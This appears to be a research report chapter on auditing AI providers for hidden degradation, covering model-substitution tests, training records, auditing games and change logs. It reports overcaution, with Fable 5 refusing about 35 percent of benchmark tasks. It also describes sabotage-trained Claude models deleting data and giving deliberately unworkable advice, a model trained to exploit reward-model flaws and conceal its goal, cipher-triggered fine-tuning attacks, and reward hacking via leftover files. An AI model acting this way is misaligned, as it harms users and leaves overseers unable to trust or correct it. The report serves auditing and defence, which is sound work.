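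*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators ran Fable 5 through Claude Code on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and had to search the session logs to learn which model had done the work. Fable 5 had refused about 35 percent of the tasks, sometimes partway through. Its pass rate was 22.8 percent on the tasks it finished alone and 17.6 percent on those that involved Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 24.0 percent overall and 23.8 percent on the tasks that Fable 5 did unaided, so the gap between the two models was 2.0 points on the combined scores but only 1.0 point on Fable 5's own work. The evaluators could separate these results only because Anthropic had logged each switch between models.

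### Detecting a different model from the outside

If a provider doesn't log the switch, or won't share the log, an auditor can try to infer from the text that another model wrote it. Researchers have built several tests for this, mostly to catch resellers that bill for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), *Real Money, Fake Models* examined unofficial resellers, known as shadow APIs, and found that about 45.8 percent of endpoints (the addresses that programs send requests to) failed an identity check. The output of one endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched that of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model.

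Asking a model its name does little to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told three models in the system prompt that they were Meta's LLaMA, which greatly reduced how often the models identified themselves correctly. Even correct replies rarely include a model's size or numerical precision.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole batches of text instead. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the suspect service and from a trusted copy of the model, called the reference. For any two answers to the same prompt, k counts the positions where both have the same token. The test then calculates

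D = average k within the service's answers + average k within the reference's answers − 2 × average k between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers should match across the sets about as often as within them, so D should be close to zero. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the sets to see how large D gets by chance, as in the test for a changed prompt.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the method had a median power of 77.4 percent for detecting models that had lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark. It nearly always caught a swap to an unrelated model, but caught some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about 75 percent of the time. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. A difference doesn't prove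 that the answers were worse or that anyone meant to deceive.

A provider can defeat this test by switching models only some of the time. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a lower-precision version. They also describe a provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions and sends them to the genuine model.

Newer methods are better at detecting when only some requests go to a substitute model. *KBF* (2026) uses numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 endpoints, with no false alarms in 16 controls, and in simulations it caught 95 percent of cases where only 15 percent of requests went to a substitute. Zhang and colleagues ask for random digits or coin flips, because each model's answers are biased in their own way. When a substitute handled 30 percent of requests,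 they detected it 85 percent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of tests. That figure covers only pairs of models that their method could tell apart well enough in advance.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor runs her own copy of that model over each answer and calculates

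z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

For the token at position t, sₜ measures how unlikely the token is under the model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of sₜ expected when the model itself chooses the token. An answer typical of the model has a z near 0. The auditor first adjusts for the provider's randomness setting, which shifts z for all the answers together, and then counts the answers with z above 3. In the four test setups, an endpoint failed if more than five to eight of 200 answers were above that threshold.

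When a substitute model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, the method raised an alarm at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, and in one such setting its alarm rate never exceeded 7 percent. This gap is serious because a provider might well fall back to its own previous release. The paper comes from TokenRhythm Technologies, which developed the method, so an independent trial would be useful.

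All of these tests need a trusted reference for comparison, which limits their use against hidden degradation. The test by Mei and colleagues requires the weights of the advertised model, which nobody outside Anthropic has for Fable 5. The others can use an official API as the reference, but not when the official provider is the suspect, because its API is then what is being tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) also warns that passing the equality test does not certify honest service beyond the samples tested.

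Routing by topic makes this worse. In most of the experiments, the provider is assumed to swap models at random, whereas a filter swaps them on chosen subjects. A rule that diverts questions about network security would never divert a request for random digits. The auditor would have to use a method that works with ordinary prompts, and write those prompts about the suspect topic.

She has one advantage in detecting a silent fallback, because the likely substitute is often sold under its own name. She could train a classifier to tell Opus 4.8's writing from Fable 5's and run it on a hundred answers about the suspect topic. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such classifiers were about 98 percent accurate for different models and about 80 percent accurate for larger and smaller models in the same series. Even 80 percent accuracy would be enough to expose a complete switch over a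 hundred answers, provided each model's style stays much the same across topics.

Identifying the model behind an answer would not reveal degradation if the right model wrote it under a rewritten prompt or at lower effort. Zhang and colleagues leave changes of reasoning effort out of their audit because, they argue, a reseller paid by the token gains nothing from them. But a provider that wants to weaken answers on one topic has other motives. To detect these changes, the auditor needs either the filter record or a direct comparison of quality.

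### Whether disclosure would help people evade the filters

Providers have a reasonable objection to opening these records. Someone who knows exactly what a filter detects can word a request to avoid it. A detailed definition with borderline examples would help an attacker a great deal, and a copy of the classifier would help even more, because the attacker could test thousands of wordings on their own computer without alerting anyone.

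The fields differ a lot, though, in how much they would help someone evade a filter. Anthropic already publishes its main filter categories, and its API returns the category whenever it blocks a Fable 5 request. A threshold of 0.8 is of little use to someone who can't see their own request's score. Monthly trigger counts by broad topic would help even less, so a provider could probably publish them.

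An auditor can read the definitions and the list of exempted accounts that are withheld from the public, under confidentiality terms. She doesn't need to take the classifier away, because she could write a few thousand test requests, have the provider score them on its own machines while she watches, and compare the results with the written definition. She or her firm could still leak something, and that risk grows with the number of auditors. If a definition leaks, the provider can retune the filter, but this takes some work and leaves protection weaker for a period.

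The objection is weakest for the action field. Attackers benefit from learning that flagged requests get weaker answers instead of refusals, because they will then distrust the answers they receive. But telling an auditor in confidence doesn't inform attackers, and an auditor who isn't told may not know there is any degradation to look for.

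## Fine-tuning data and training records as audit evidence

Fine-tuning can put a weakness into a model's weights, so an auditor may find nothing wrong with the system prompt, the filters or the routing rules and still see worse answers on one topic. Nobody can read such a weakness directly from billions of numbers, but the auditor can ask what data the provider trained the model on, what rules it used to choose and grade that data, and what the results were after each stage of training.

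### DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

Output tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, revealed a topic-specific weakness but not its cause. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the tests. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products, so it has a commercial interest in reports of insecure code.

Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and a one-line system prompt. They then added irrelevant details to the prompt, for example that the code was for a financial institution "based in Tibet" or for an organisation run by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. They tried 121 versions of the prompt and sent every task five times with each, which gave 250 answers per version and 30,250 in all. Another model graded the security of each answer. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, that model identified vulnerable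 code with 91 percent accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent. With 250 answers in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, which is weak evidence when there are 120 versions to pick from. The overall pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

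The researchers ran the raw weights themselves, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the results. The model still refused 45 percent of the coding requests for Falun Gong. In some of those cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the code, but the visible answer was a one-line refusal. That behaviour must therefore have come from the weights too.

CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to assess the cause. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Communist Party values might have linked certain names with bad behaviour in general. If so, the weakness is an accident and falls outside the definition of hidden degradation, but the model's answers would look the same if DeepSeek had done it on purpose.

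An auditor with DeepSeek's training records could search the fine-tuning data for Tibet, check whether any matching examples contain code, and rerun the 50 tasks on copies of the model from before and after each training stage. She might start with the smaller model CrowdStrike tested, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. It showed much the same biases, often more strongly. The biases seem to have passed through those answers, which are probably a far smaller dataset than everything DeepSeek-R1 learned from.

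### What a training record contains

Few companies publish anything like a full training record for a commercial model, but researchers have done so for a model they built to be audited. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B to pursue a hidden goal and released it with its training data. Their account covers most of what an auditor would ask for.

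| Part of the record | What Sheshadri and colleagues reported |
|---|---|
| Datasets and their provenance | A collection of synthetic documents from an earlier project; prompts from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations; answers written by the partly trained model |
| Prompts used to generate the data | System prompts and prefilled openings that brought out the unwanted behaviour to varying degrees |
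| Filtering rules | Removal of any example involving five behaviours that the researchers had set aside for testing |
| Grading | A model counted the unwanted behaviours in each answer, and training favoured the two highest-scoring answers over the two lowest |
| Hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) | Batch size 32; learning rate 0.00002 in the first stage and 0.0000005 in the next two |
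| Adapters | One of rank 256 for each stage, all added together at the end |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the model) | Test results after each of the three stages |

The record should also include a hash of every dataset and checkpoint. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. If the provider lists the hashes when training ends, an auditor can later check whether a file she is given is the one the provider listed. The hash doesn't show whether the provider trained on that file, so she needs other evidence for that.

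Providers may delete the most informative text before training begins. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) instructed a version of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, collected its answers, removed the instruction and the reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on what remained. In one example, a user asked whether an account needed an admin role for a task, and Claude answered that a more restrictive role might be enough. The deleted reasoning shows that Claude suggested this role because it would not work. Someone reading only the finished example would see a cautious answer, possibly a little wrong, and would have no reason to suspect sabotage. The deleted instruction would show them that Claude had been told to sabotage the work.

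In reinforcement learning, the training records may contain no example answers, only prompts and a grader. The grader may be a reward model (a model trained to score answers) or a general model following written instructions. If it gave low marks to detailed answers about chip design, training could teach the model to be vague about the topic even though the prompts looked innocent. The auditor would need the grading instructions and, preferably, permission to test how the grader scores answers of known quality on several topics.

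### Searching, comparing and tracing

The simplest way to use the record is to search the data for the suspect topic. A keyword search finds exact words, while a semantic search compares embeddings to find passages on the same subject in different words. Suppose the provider of the programmer's chatbot fine-tuned it on 100,000 examples, of which 1,200 concern network code. The auditor could compare those 1,200 with the examples on database code. If the network answers average 90 words and the database answers 300, and the short ones all came from one batch, she would ask who ordered the batch and with what instructions. The difference might be harmless, since a supplier could have preferred brief answers.

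An auditor can compare checkpoints to get a baseline, which output tests often lack. She runs the same network and database tasks on the copies saved before and after each training stage. If the network score drops after the second stage and the database score barely moves, the weakness entered in that stage. She needs the database tasks as a control because an early checkpoint may not yet answer questions conversationally and may score badly on everything.

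Early checkpoints can also reveal what a model is later trained to conceal. Sheshadri and colleagues ran an automated interviewer 100 times at each training stage to try to get their model to disclose its hidden goal. The interviewer succeeded after the first and second stages. The third stage trained the model to conceal the goal, and the disclosure rate fell almost to zero, even when the interviewer already knew the secret. An auditor with only the finished model would have learned very little from such interviews.

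Once she has a bad answer and a suspect stage, she can try to trace the answer to particular examples. A training step on example i changes the weights by −ηgᵢ, where η is the learning rate and gᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on that example. If gₐ is the gradient of the error on the bad answer a, meaning how far the model is from producing it, then the step changes that error by about

−η (gᵢ · gₐ)

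When gᵢ · gₐ is positive, the step made the bad answer more likely. Adding up these amounts over the recorded steps ranks the examples. The calculation needs white-box access, saved checkpoints and the learning rate, and it is only an approximation. To confirm the result, the auditor would ask the provider for a data ablation test, which repeats the stage without the top-ranked examples to see whether the weakness disappears. This test is affordable for a small fine-tuning run but very expensive for a large one.

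### The hidden-objective auditing game

Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic ran the best-known trial of such methods in 2025 and summarised it in a forum post, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. One team trained a model to have a hidden objective. Four other teams investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it.

The objective concerned reward models. The training team wrote synthetic documents describing 52 flaws in the reward models that developers supposedly use, and trained the model on them as ordinary text. According to the documents, reward models give high scores to answers that put chocolate in recipes, recommend films, write whole numbers with decimal places or urge people to vote. The team next fine-tuned the model on examples that exploited 47 of the flaws. It then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that actually had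 them, and penalised the model for admitting that it was exploiting them.

The team had left the other five flaws out of the later stages, so the model had encountered them only in the documents. It exploited those as well, along with new flaws that the researchers described to it in a prompt. This suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, rather than 47 separate habits.

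The four teams had different access, as a reader's published notes on the paper, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, record.

| Team | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No, API only | No | No |

All the teams knew that the model behaved suspiciously, and they had to explain why and predict what else it would do. Between them, they searched the training data by keyword and by meaning, wrote the openings of answers for the model to continue, and looked for revealing features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many features, some of which have a recognisable meaning.

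Access to the data made the problem much easier, because the synthetic documents described the flaws in plain words. An auditor who noticed chocolate in a savoury recipe could search the data for "chocolate" and find a document about what reward models like, which would give her both an explanation and more flaws to test. Without the data, Team 4 could collect any number of odd recipes but had to get the explanation from a model that had learned not to give it.

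Researchers could still find clues to the flaws without the data. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the original project's results for two other techniques. When the researchers let the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 percent of the samples revealed something about the flaws. When they had it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely, 11.4 percent did. At that rate, 20 attempts would have a 91 percent chance of producing at least one clue. However, an ordinary chat interface may not allow either technique, and both failed on the replicated model after it was trained in concealment.

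The game can't show how much the data contributed by itself, because the three successful teams also had the weights. Only one team, team 4, lacked them. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams had failed through bad luck, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was team 4.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a way to measure how much each tool helps. An AI agent plays the same game many times, with and without a given tool, and the researchers compare its average performance. If the data search were the only tool varied, the difference would measure how much it helps, at least for that agent.

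The way the training team planted the objective probably made data search look more useful than it would be against hidden degradation. A provider that wanted vague answers about chip design would fine-tune on vague answers and would have no reason to include documents explaining them. Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, planted by several methods. An auditing agent uncovered the behaviours more easily in models trained on descriptive documents than in models trained on demonstrations. The agent also did best with black-box tools, which suggests that more access does not always give better results.

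### An auditing agent for fine-tuning jobs

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured the value of training data more directly, though for a different threat, posed by customers. OpenAI and other companies let customers upload data to fine-tune a commercial model, and a customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, received the customer's dataset and could question both the original and the fine-tuned model. It could also request a summary of the whole dataset, run code, and test the models on 330 harmful requests. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers prepared eight attacks, each with a dataset that passed ordinary content moderation, and five benign fine-tuned models. They ran 20 audits of each model with each combination of tools.

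| Tools the agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 1.4% |
| The standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Reading the training data | 23.1% |
| Reading the data and questioning both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a harmful-request test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Reading the data alone worked far better than questioning the models alone. The data helped mainly by showing the agent what to ask. In one attack, the customer taught the model a cipher, and the model gave harmful answers only to requests written in it. The model would refuse if asked in plain English how to make a bomb. The agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher, sent an encoded question and decoded the harmful reply. The data could help an auditor find hidden degradation in the same way, because it might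 contain the account code or phrase that triggers the degradation.

The percentages are imprecise because each combination of tools had only 100 audits of benign models. A 1 percent false-positive rate therefore means a single false alarm, and one unusual audit can move the threshold a long way. At that rate, adding the dataset summary to the tools in the table's fifth row cut detection from 47.7 to 4.2 percent, and then adding the ability to run code raised it to 56.2 percent. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, detection was between 57 and 61 percent for all three combinations. With only the data and the two models, combining ten audits into one judgement raised detection from 5.6 to 49.4 percent with no false alarms.

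The agent was weakest on subtle, unintended damage. Fine-tuning on innocent data can slightly loosen a model's safeguards, and the more tools the agent had, the more often it found such damage and gave a benign model a high score. One benign model, fine-tuned on Kashmiri text, sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. The agent detected real damage but could not tell whether it was deliberate, and making that distinction is a large part of auditing for hidden degradation.

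Two other differences limit how far the experiment applies to auditing a provider. Egler and colleagues instructed the agent to score harm, so a dataset that only made answers about network code less thorough would probably have received a score near zero. The agent could also rely on having the right dataset, because the provider had received the file and run the training. An auditor investigating the provider would depend on that provider to supply the right dataset.

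### What Anthropic reviews before a release

Section 6.2.2 of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is called a "training data review". The title could mislead an auditor, because the section covers how the model behaved during reinforcement learning and does not examine the datasets used for fine-tuning. Another Anthropic system card has a section with nearly the same name.

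Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of training. Two older Claude models summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points. They found stretches of unreadable reasoning, the worst of which occurred in a card puzzle. They also found cases where the model recovered the answer to a task from leftover files, or submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. They saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

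An outside auditor would learn a great deal from the transcripts, but the reviewers were looking for ways the model departed from what its trainers wanted. If the trainers had wanted weaker answers on some topic and the grader had rewarded them, those answers would have looked normal to them. The card lists only broad sources for the datasets, such as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

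Summarizing summaries can also lose evidence. Treutlein and colleagues tested this on three models fine-tuned to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. The sabotage models resembled hidden degradation in some respects. They deleted data and broke code, but they also gave unhelpful answers, mostly when the work was Anthropic's, and they scored about as well as the benign models on general benchmarks. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations and wrote a report that flagged only one of the three sabotage models. The summaries of individual conversations had almost always described the sabotage correctly, but this information was lost when the agent combined thousands of them.

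A human auditor then read the highest-scoring conversations and correctly identified all five models within two hours. He did this without access to training data, which is good evidence that output tests can sometimes suffice. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that its goal was sabotage. An auditor who receives a training-data review should ask for the individual summaries with the worst ratings, because the overall conclusion may omit them.

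### Harmless-looking data that passes on a trait

Sometimes even reading all of the training data can't help. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection with that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues devised in 2025. The researchers tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of these lists and ask it for its favourite animal. The student names cats much more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

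The effect extends beyond numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found it in faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The paper concludes that filtering data by its content appears insufficient. The subliminal dataset was also the hardest of the eight attacks to detect in the auditing-agent experiment.

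Nief and colleagues give reasons to worry less about subliminal learning. In their tests on open models, it depended on LoRA, the common method for training adapters. It was strongest at an intermediate rank (the width of the adapter's two thin matrices) and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. A Qwen model fine-tuned with its default system prompt named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when tested with the same prompt and in 12.9 percent when tested with none. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9 percent. OpenAI's models reliably show the effect too, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA is responsible.

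The default system prompt acted as a trigger, so an auditor who tested the Qwen model without it would have seen almost nothing. Auditors should therefore test checkpoints with the system prompts that real users get. They should also check the training records for the rank of any adapter.

Subliminal learning mostly requires the teacher and student to be the same model, and the evidence for transfer between different models is mixed. The experiments have passed on preferences and harmful attitudes, which are quite different from poor performance on network code. If a provider did use subliminal learning to make a model worse at network code, the provenance records would matter more than the data. They would identify the teacher and its system prompt, where an instruction to love cats or be careless about network code would be easy to spot. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* likewise suggests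 tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it.

### A few documents in a very large dataset

A small number of harmful examples can be enough to change a model, however large the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text, and the attack needed roughly the same number of malicious documents in each dataset. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

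Random sampling is likely to miss so few documents. If 200 documents out of ten million carried the harmful pattern, an auditor who read 20,000 of them at random would have a 33 percent chance of seeing any. Reading the whole collection is impractical, since 260 billion tokens would take a person nearly 1,500 years at 250 words a minute without a break. Sampling can also fail on fine-tuning sets, though they are much smaller. In one of the attacks in Egler and colleagues' experiment, 1 percent of the examples were harmful, and an agent that looked at 20 random examples would miss them all more than four times out of five. The agent caught this attack when it had a summary of the whole dataset.

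Searching the fine-tuning data by topic works better than sampling it when the degradation is limited to one topic, as it often is. If the harmful documents have to mention network security to affect answers about it, a search for that term will find them among a manageable number of others. But if the trigger is an account number or an odd phrase, the auditor may never think to search for it.

An outsider can also plant poisoned documents on web pages that a provider later collects. The provider would not have chosen the resulting weakness, so it would not be hidden degradation. Provenance again helps more than content, because it can show whether the documents came from a public website or from the provider's own staff.

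### Runs that are missing from the record

All of this assumes the record is complete. A provider could fine-tune a model on 500 weak answers about chip design, deploy the result, and leave that run out of an otherwise accurate record. It could also omit a run through carelessness, since teams try many versions and may not note which one went into the product. A company that starts from another developer's model may have no records of the earlier stages. For example, the record for the replicated auditing game begins with Llama 3.3 and covers nothing that Meta did before releasing it.

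For adapters, the auditor can check completeness with arithmetic, provided that she has the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues kept each stage's adapter fixed while they trained the next and added all three together at the end. The deployed weights should therefore satisfy

W_deployed − W_original − (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃) = 0

where each Δ is the change made by one recorded adapter, and small rounding errors are acceptable. Anything left over comes from a change that the record omits. She can do this on the provider's computers without taking a copy of the weights away.

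Where the provider trained all the weights, the auditor can compare checkpoint hashes. The final checkpoint of each stage should be identical to the starting checkpoint of the next, and the last checkpoint should match the model in use. A mismatch reveals a missing run between two stages. The comparison would not reveal extra data inside a recorded stage, since the provider could list 50,000 examples and train on 50,500.

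She could ask the provider to repeat that stage with only the listed data. The new weights would not match the old ones exactly, because training involves chance and differs slightly between machines, so she would have to compare the two models' scores on the suspect topic. If the repeated version solved 80 percent of the chip-design tasks and the deployed version solved 70 percent, she would have good grounds to ask for the missing 500 examples. To avoid paying to repeat a large stage in full, she could ask the provider to save frequent checkpoints during training and then repeat a short stretch between two that she chooses after training ends.

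## Change logs and tamper-evident audit trails

Prompts, filters, settings and weights all change, so an auditor investigating an answer from last month has to find out which versions were running at the time. Even the provider can find this hard. In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful, and Anthropic took weeks to work out why.

### Three changes to Claude Code

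Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, an engineering post from late April, traced the complaints to three changes.

On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes took so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. It reversed the change on April 7.

On March 26, it released a change meant to make it quicker and cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. The model kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10.

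On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. An ablation test with a broader set of evaluations then showed a 3 percent drop on one of them, and the company removed the line on April 20.

On the available evidence, the damage was accidental. Anthropic chose the lower effort, but it told users in a dialog box and expected only a slight loss. The caching bug was a mistake, and Anthropic added the length limit because a new model was wordy. None of the changes singled out a topic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes one of several users who doubted the stated reasons. This user suspected that Anthropic was using latency as an excuse to save money on idle sessions. If true, this would explain clearing the reasoning once, but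 not the bug that kept clearing it.

Each change got through Anthropic's testing for a different reason. Evaluations had detected the small loss from lower effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The length limit passed weeks of internal testing because the evaluations were too narrow. The caching bug got through human and automated code review and several kinds of software test, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

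Anthropic called these idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

The changes also overlapped.

| Dates | Who was affected |
|---|---|
| March 4 to 26 | Users on the default effort |
| March 26 to April 7 | The same users, and anyone who returned to an idle session |
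| April 7 to 10 | Only people who returned to idle sessions |
| April 10 to 16 | Nobody, as far as these changes go |
| April 16 to 20 | Everyone who received the new system prompt |

A programmer who set effort to high and opened a new session for every task would have noticed nothing until April 16. A colleague who kept the default effort and left his sessions open would have had trouble from March 4 to April 10, and again from April 16. Their complaints would have seemed to contradict each other. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes the combined effect as a vague, gradual decline. Anthropic said it had at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

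### What users found in their own logs

Claude Code saves a file for each session on the user's computer. Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev identifies as a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 of these files on GitHub. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the same counts, and benvanik wrote that Claude had produced the text from his data.

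The analysis measured specific symptoms behind a general complaint. The number of files the model read for every file it edited fell from 6.6 in the period up to February 12 to 2.0 between March 8 and 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent, and the user interrupted it about six times as often.

The analysis was less successful at finding the cause. Anthropic had gradually stopped showing the model's reasoning between March 5 and 12, and the analysis linked this to the loss of quality. A user had independently reported the decline on March 8, when the hidden share passed half. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. He pointed instead to the effort change and a February 9 switch to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason.

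The analysis's own figures support him about the display. It estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from a signature stored with each block. The median fell from about 2,200 characters, mostly in February, to about 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after Anthropic had hidden all the reasoning.

None of the three changes in Anthropic's post can explain that February fall, since the earliest dates from March 4. Adaptive thinking fits the date, but nobody has published a test of whether it caused the fall. The March figures are also hard to interpret because the user was running many more agents on more projects. His requests rose from about 1,500 in February to 119,000 in March, though failed attempts account for part of that rise, according to the analysis.

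Anthropic could check things that its users couldn't. When another user sent in session identifiers, Cherny found that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the effort default as the cause in those sessions. He also found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and he suggested turning adaptive thinking off. Of two people who tried this and replied, one reported a huge improvement and the other got similarly poor results.

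Users' logs are also incomplete because, as McCanna notes, the local files contain only a summary of the model's reasoning. But the files belong to the users, so the provider can't choose which ones an auditor sees. SyFI TraceLab, a tool hosted by the University of Washington, analyses such files in the user's browser without uploading the raw data. Many users could run the same analysis and share only the totals.

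### What a log entry should contain

Anthropic's public *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code lists hundreds of changes by version and date. It includes the March 4 effort change for Max and Team subscribers. The April 7 entry restores high effort for Team, Enterprise and API-key users and for customers of other hosts, but doesn't mention Pro or Max subscribers. Anthropic's later post describes the reversal without limiting it to those groups. A Max subscriber who got a poor answer on April 8 couldn't tell from these two sources which default had applied to her. The entries for March 26, April 10 and April 16 contain nothing recognisable as the caching change, its fix or the length limit.

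An audit trail needs more than release notes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording technical changes and the decisions behind them in one chronological log. The table shows what an entry for the length limit might contain and how much of it Anthropic has published.

| Field | Length limit of April 2026 |
|---|---|
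| What changed | The system prompt of Claude Code |
| Old and new value | No such line before; afterwards, limits of 25 and 100 words |
| Who approved it | Not published |
| Stated reason | Opus 4.7 was too wordy |
| Products and models affected | Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |
| Share of traffic | Not published |
| Start and end | April 16 and April 20, without clock times |
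| Tests before release | Several weeks of internal testing with no regressions found |
| Tests after release | A 3 percent drop on one evaluation, for both Opus models |

A change log should record the exact old and new text or number, because an auditor can't run an ablation test from a description such as "improved the prompt". It should also name the person who approved the change. The stated reason for the change may be false, but the auditor can check it against the earlier test results and what the approver tells her.

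Each entry should also identify the version of the code. An honest engineer would have described the caching change as "clear old reasoning once", because that was the intention, and the repeated clearing was visible only in the code. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, the reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 with the other relevant code, but missed it when running on Opus 4.6.

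### Matching a drop in quality to a change

Suppose an auditor tests the programmer's chatbot every day. The chatbot solves 80 percent of network-code tasks through March 9 and 70 percent from March 10, while its score on database code stays the same. The change log has three entries for the period.

| Entry | Start | Change | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | March 2, 10:00 | System prompt gains "Keep answers short" | All |
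| 42 | March 9, 18:00 | Network-security filter's threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8; flagged requests get low reasoning effort | A random half |
| 43 | March 9, 21:00 | New software library on the servers | All |

Entry 41 came a week too early and would probably have affected database answers too. Entries 42 and 43 both fit the timing. The auditor may favour 42 because it concerns the right topic, but 43 could also be the cause if the new library handles long inputs badly and the network tasks are longer than the database ones.

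She can separate the two because the provider assigned accounts to the new threshold at random. If the filter caused the whole drop, test accounts with the new threshold should solve 60 percent of network tasks and the other accounts should solve 80 percent, for an average of 70 percent. About 80 tasks in each group would usually be enough to detect this gap. If both groups solve 70 percent, the filter isn't the cause. If the provider had changed every account at once, she would have to ask it to restore the old threshold on a test copy and rerun the tasks.

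More than one change may be responsible. Anthropic wrote that the length limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so removing either the limit or the changes it interacted with might make the problem disappear. The cause might also be something the log doesn't cover, such as a change in the auditor's grading software. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events, but people still have to work out what caused what.

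Records of earlier tests can help establish intent, which finding the cause alone doesn't do. If the provider had measured a ten-point drop before releasing the change logged as entry 42, and released it anyway without a notice, it would be hard to call the result an accident.

### Making later edits visible

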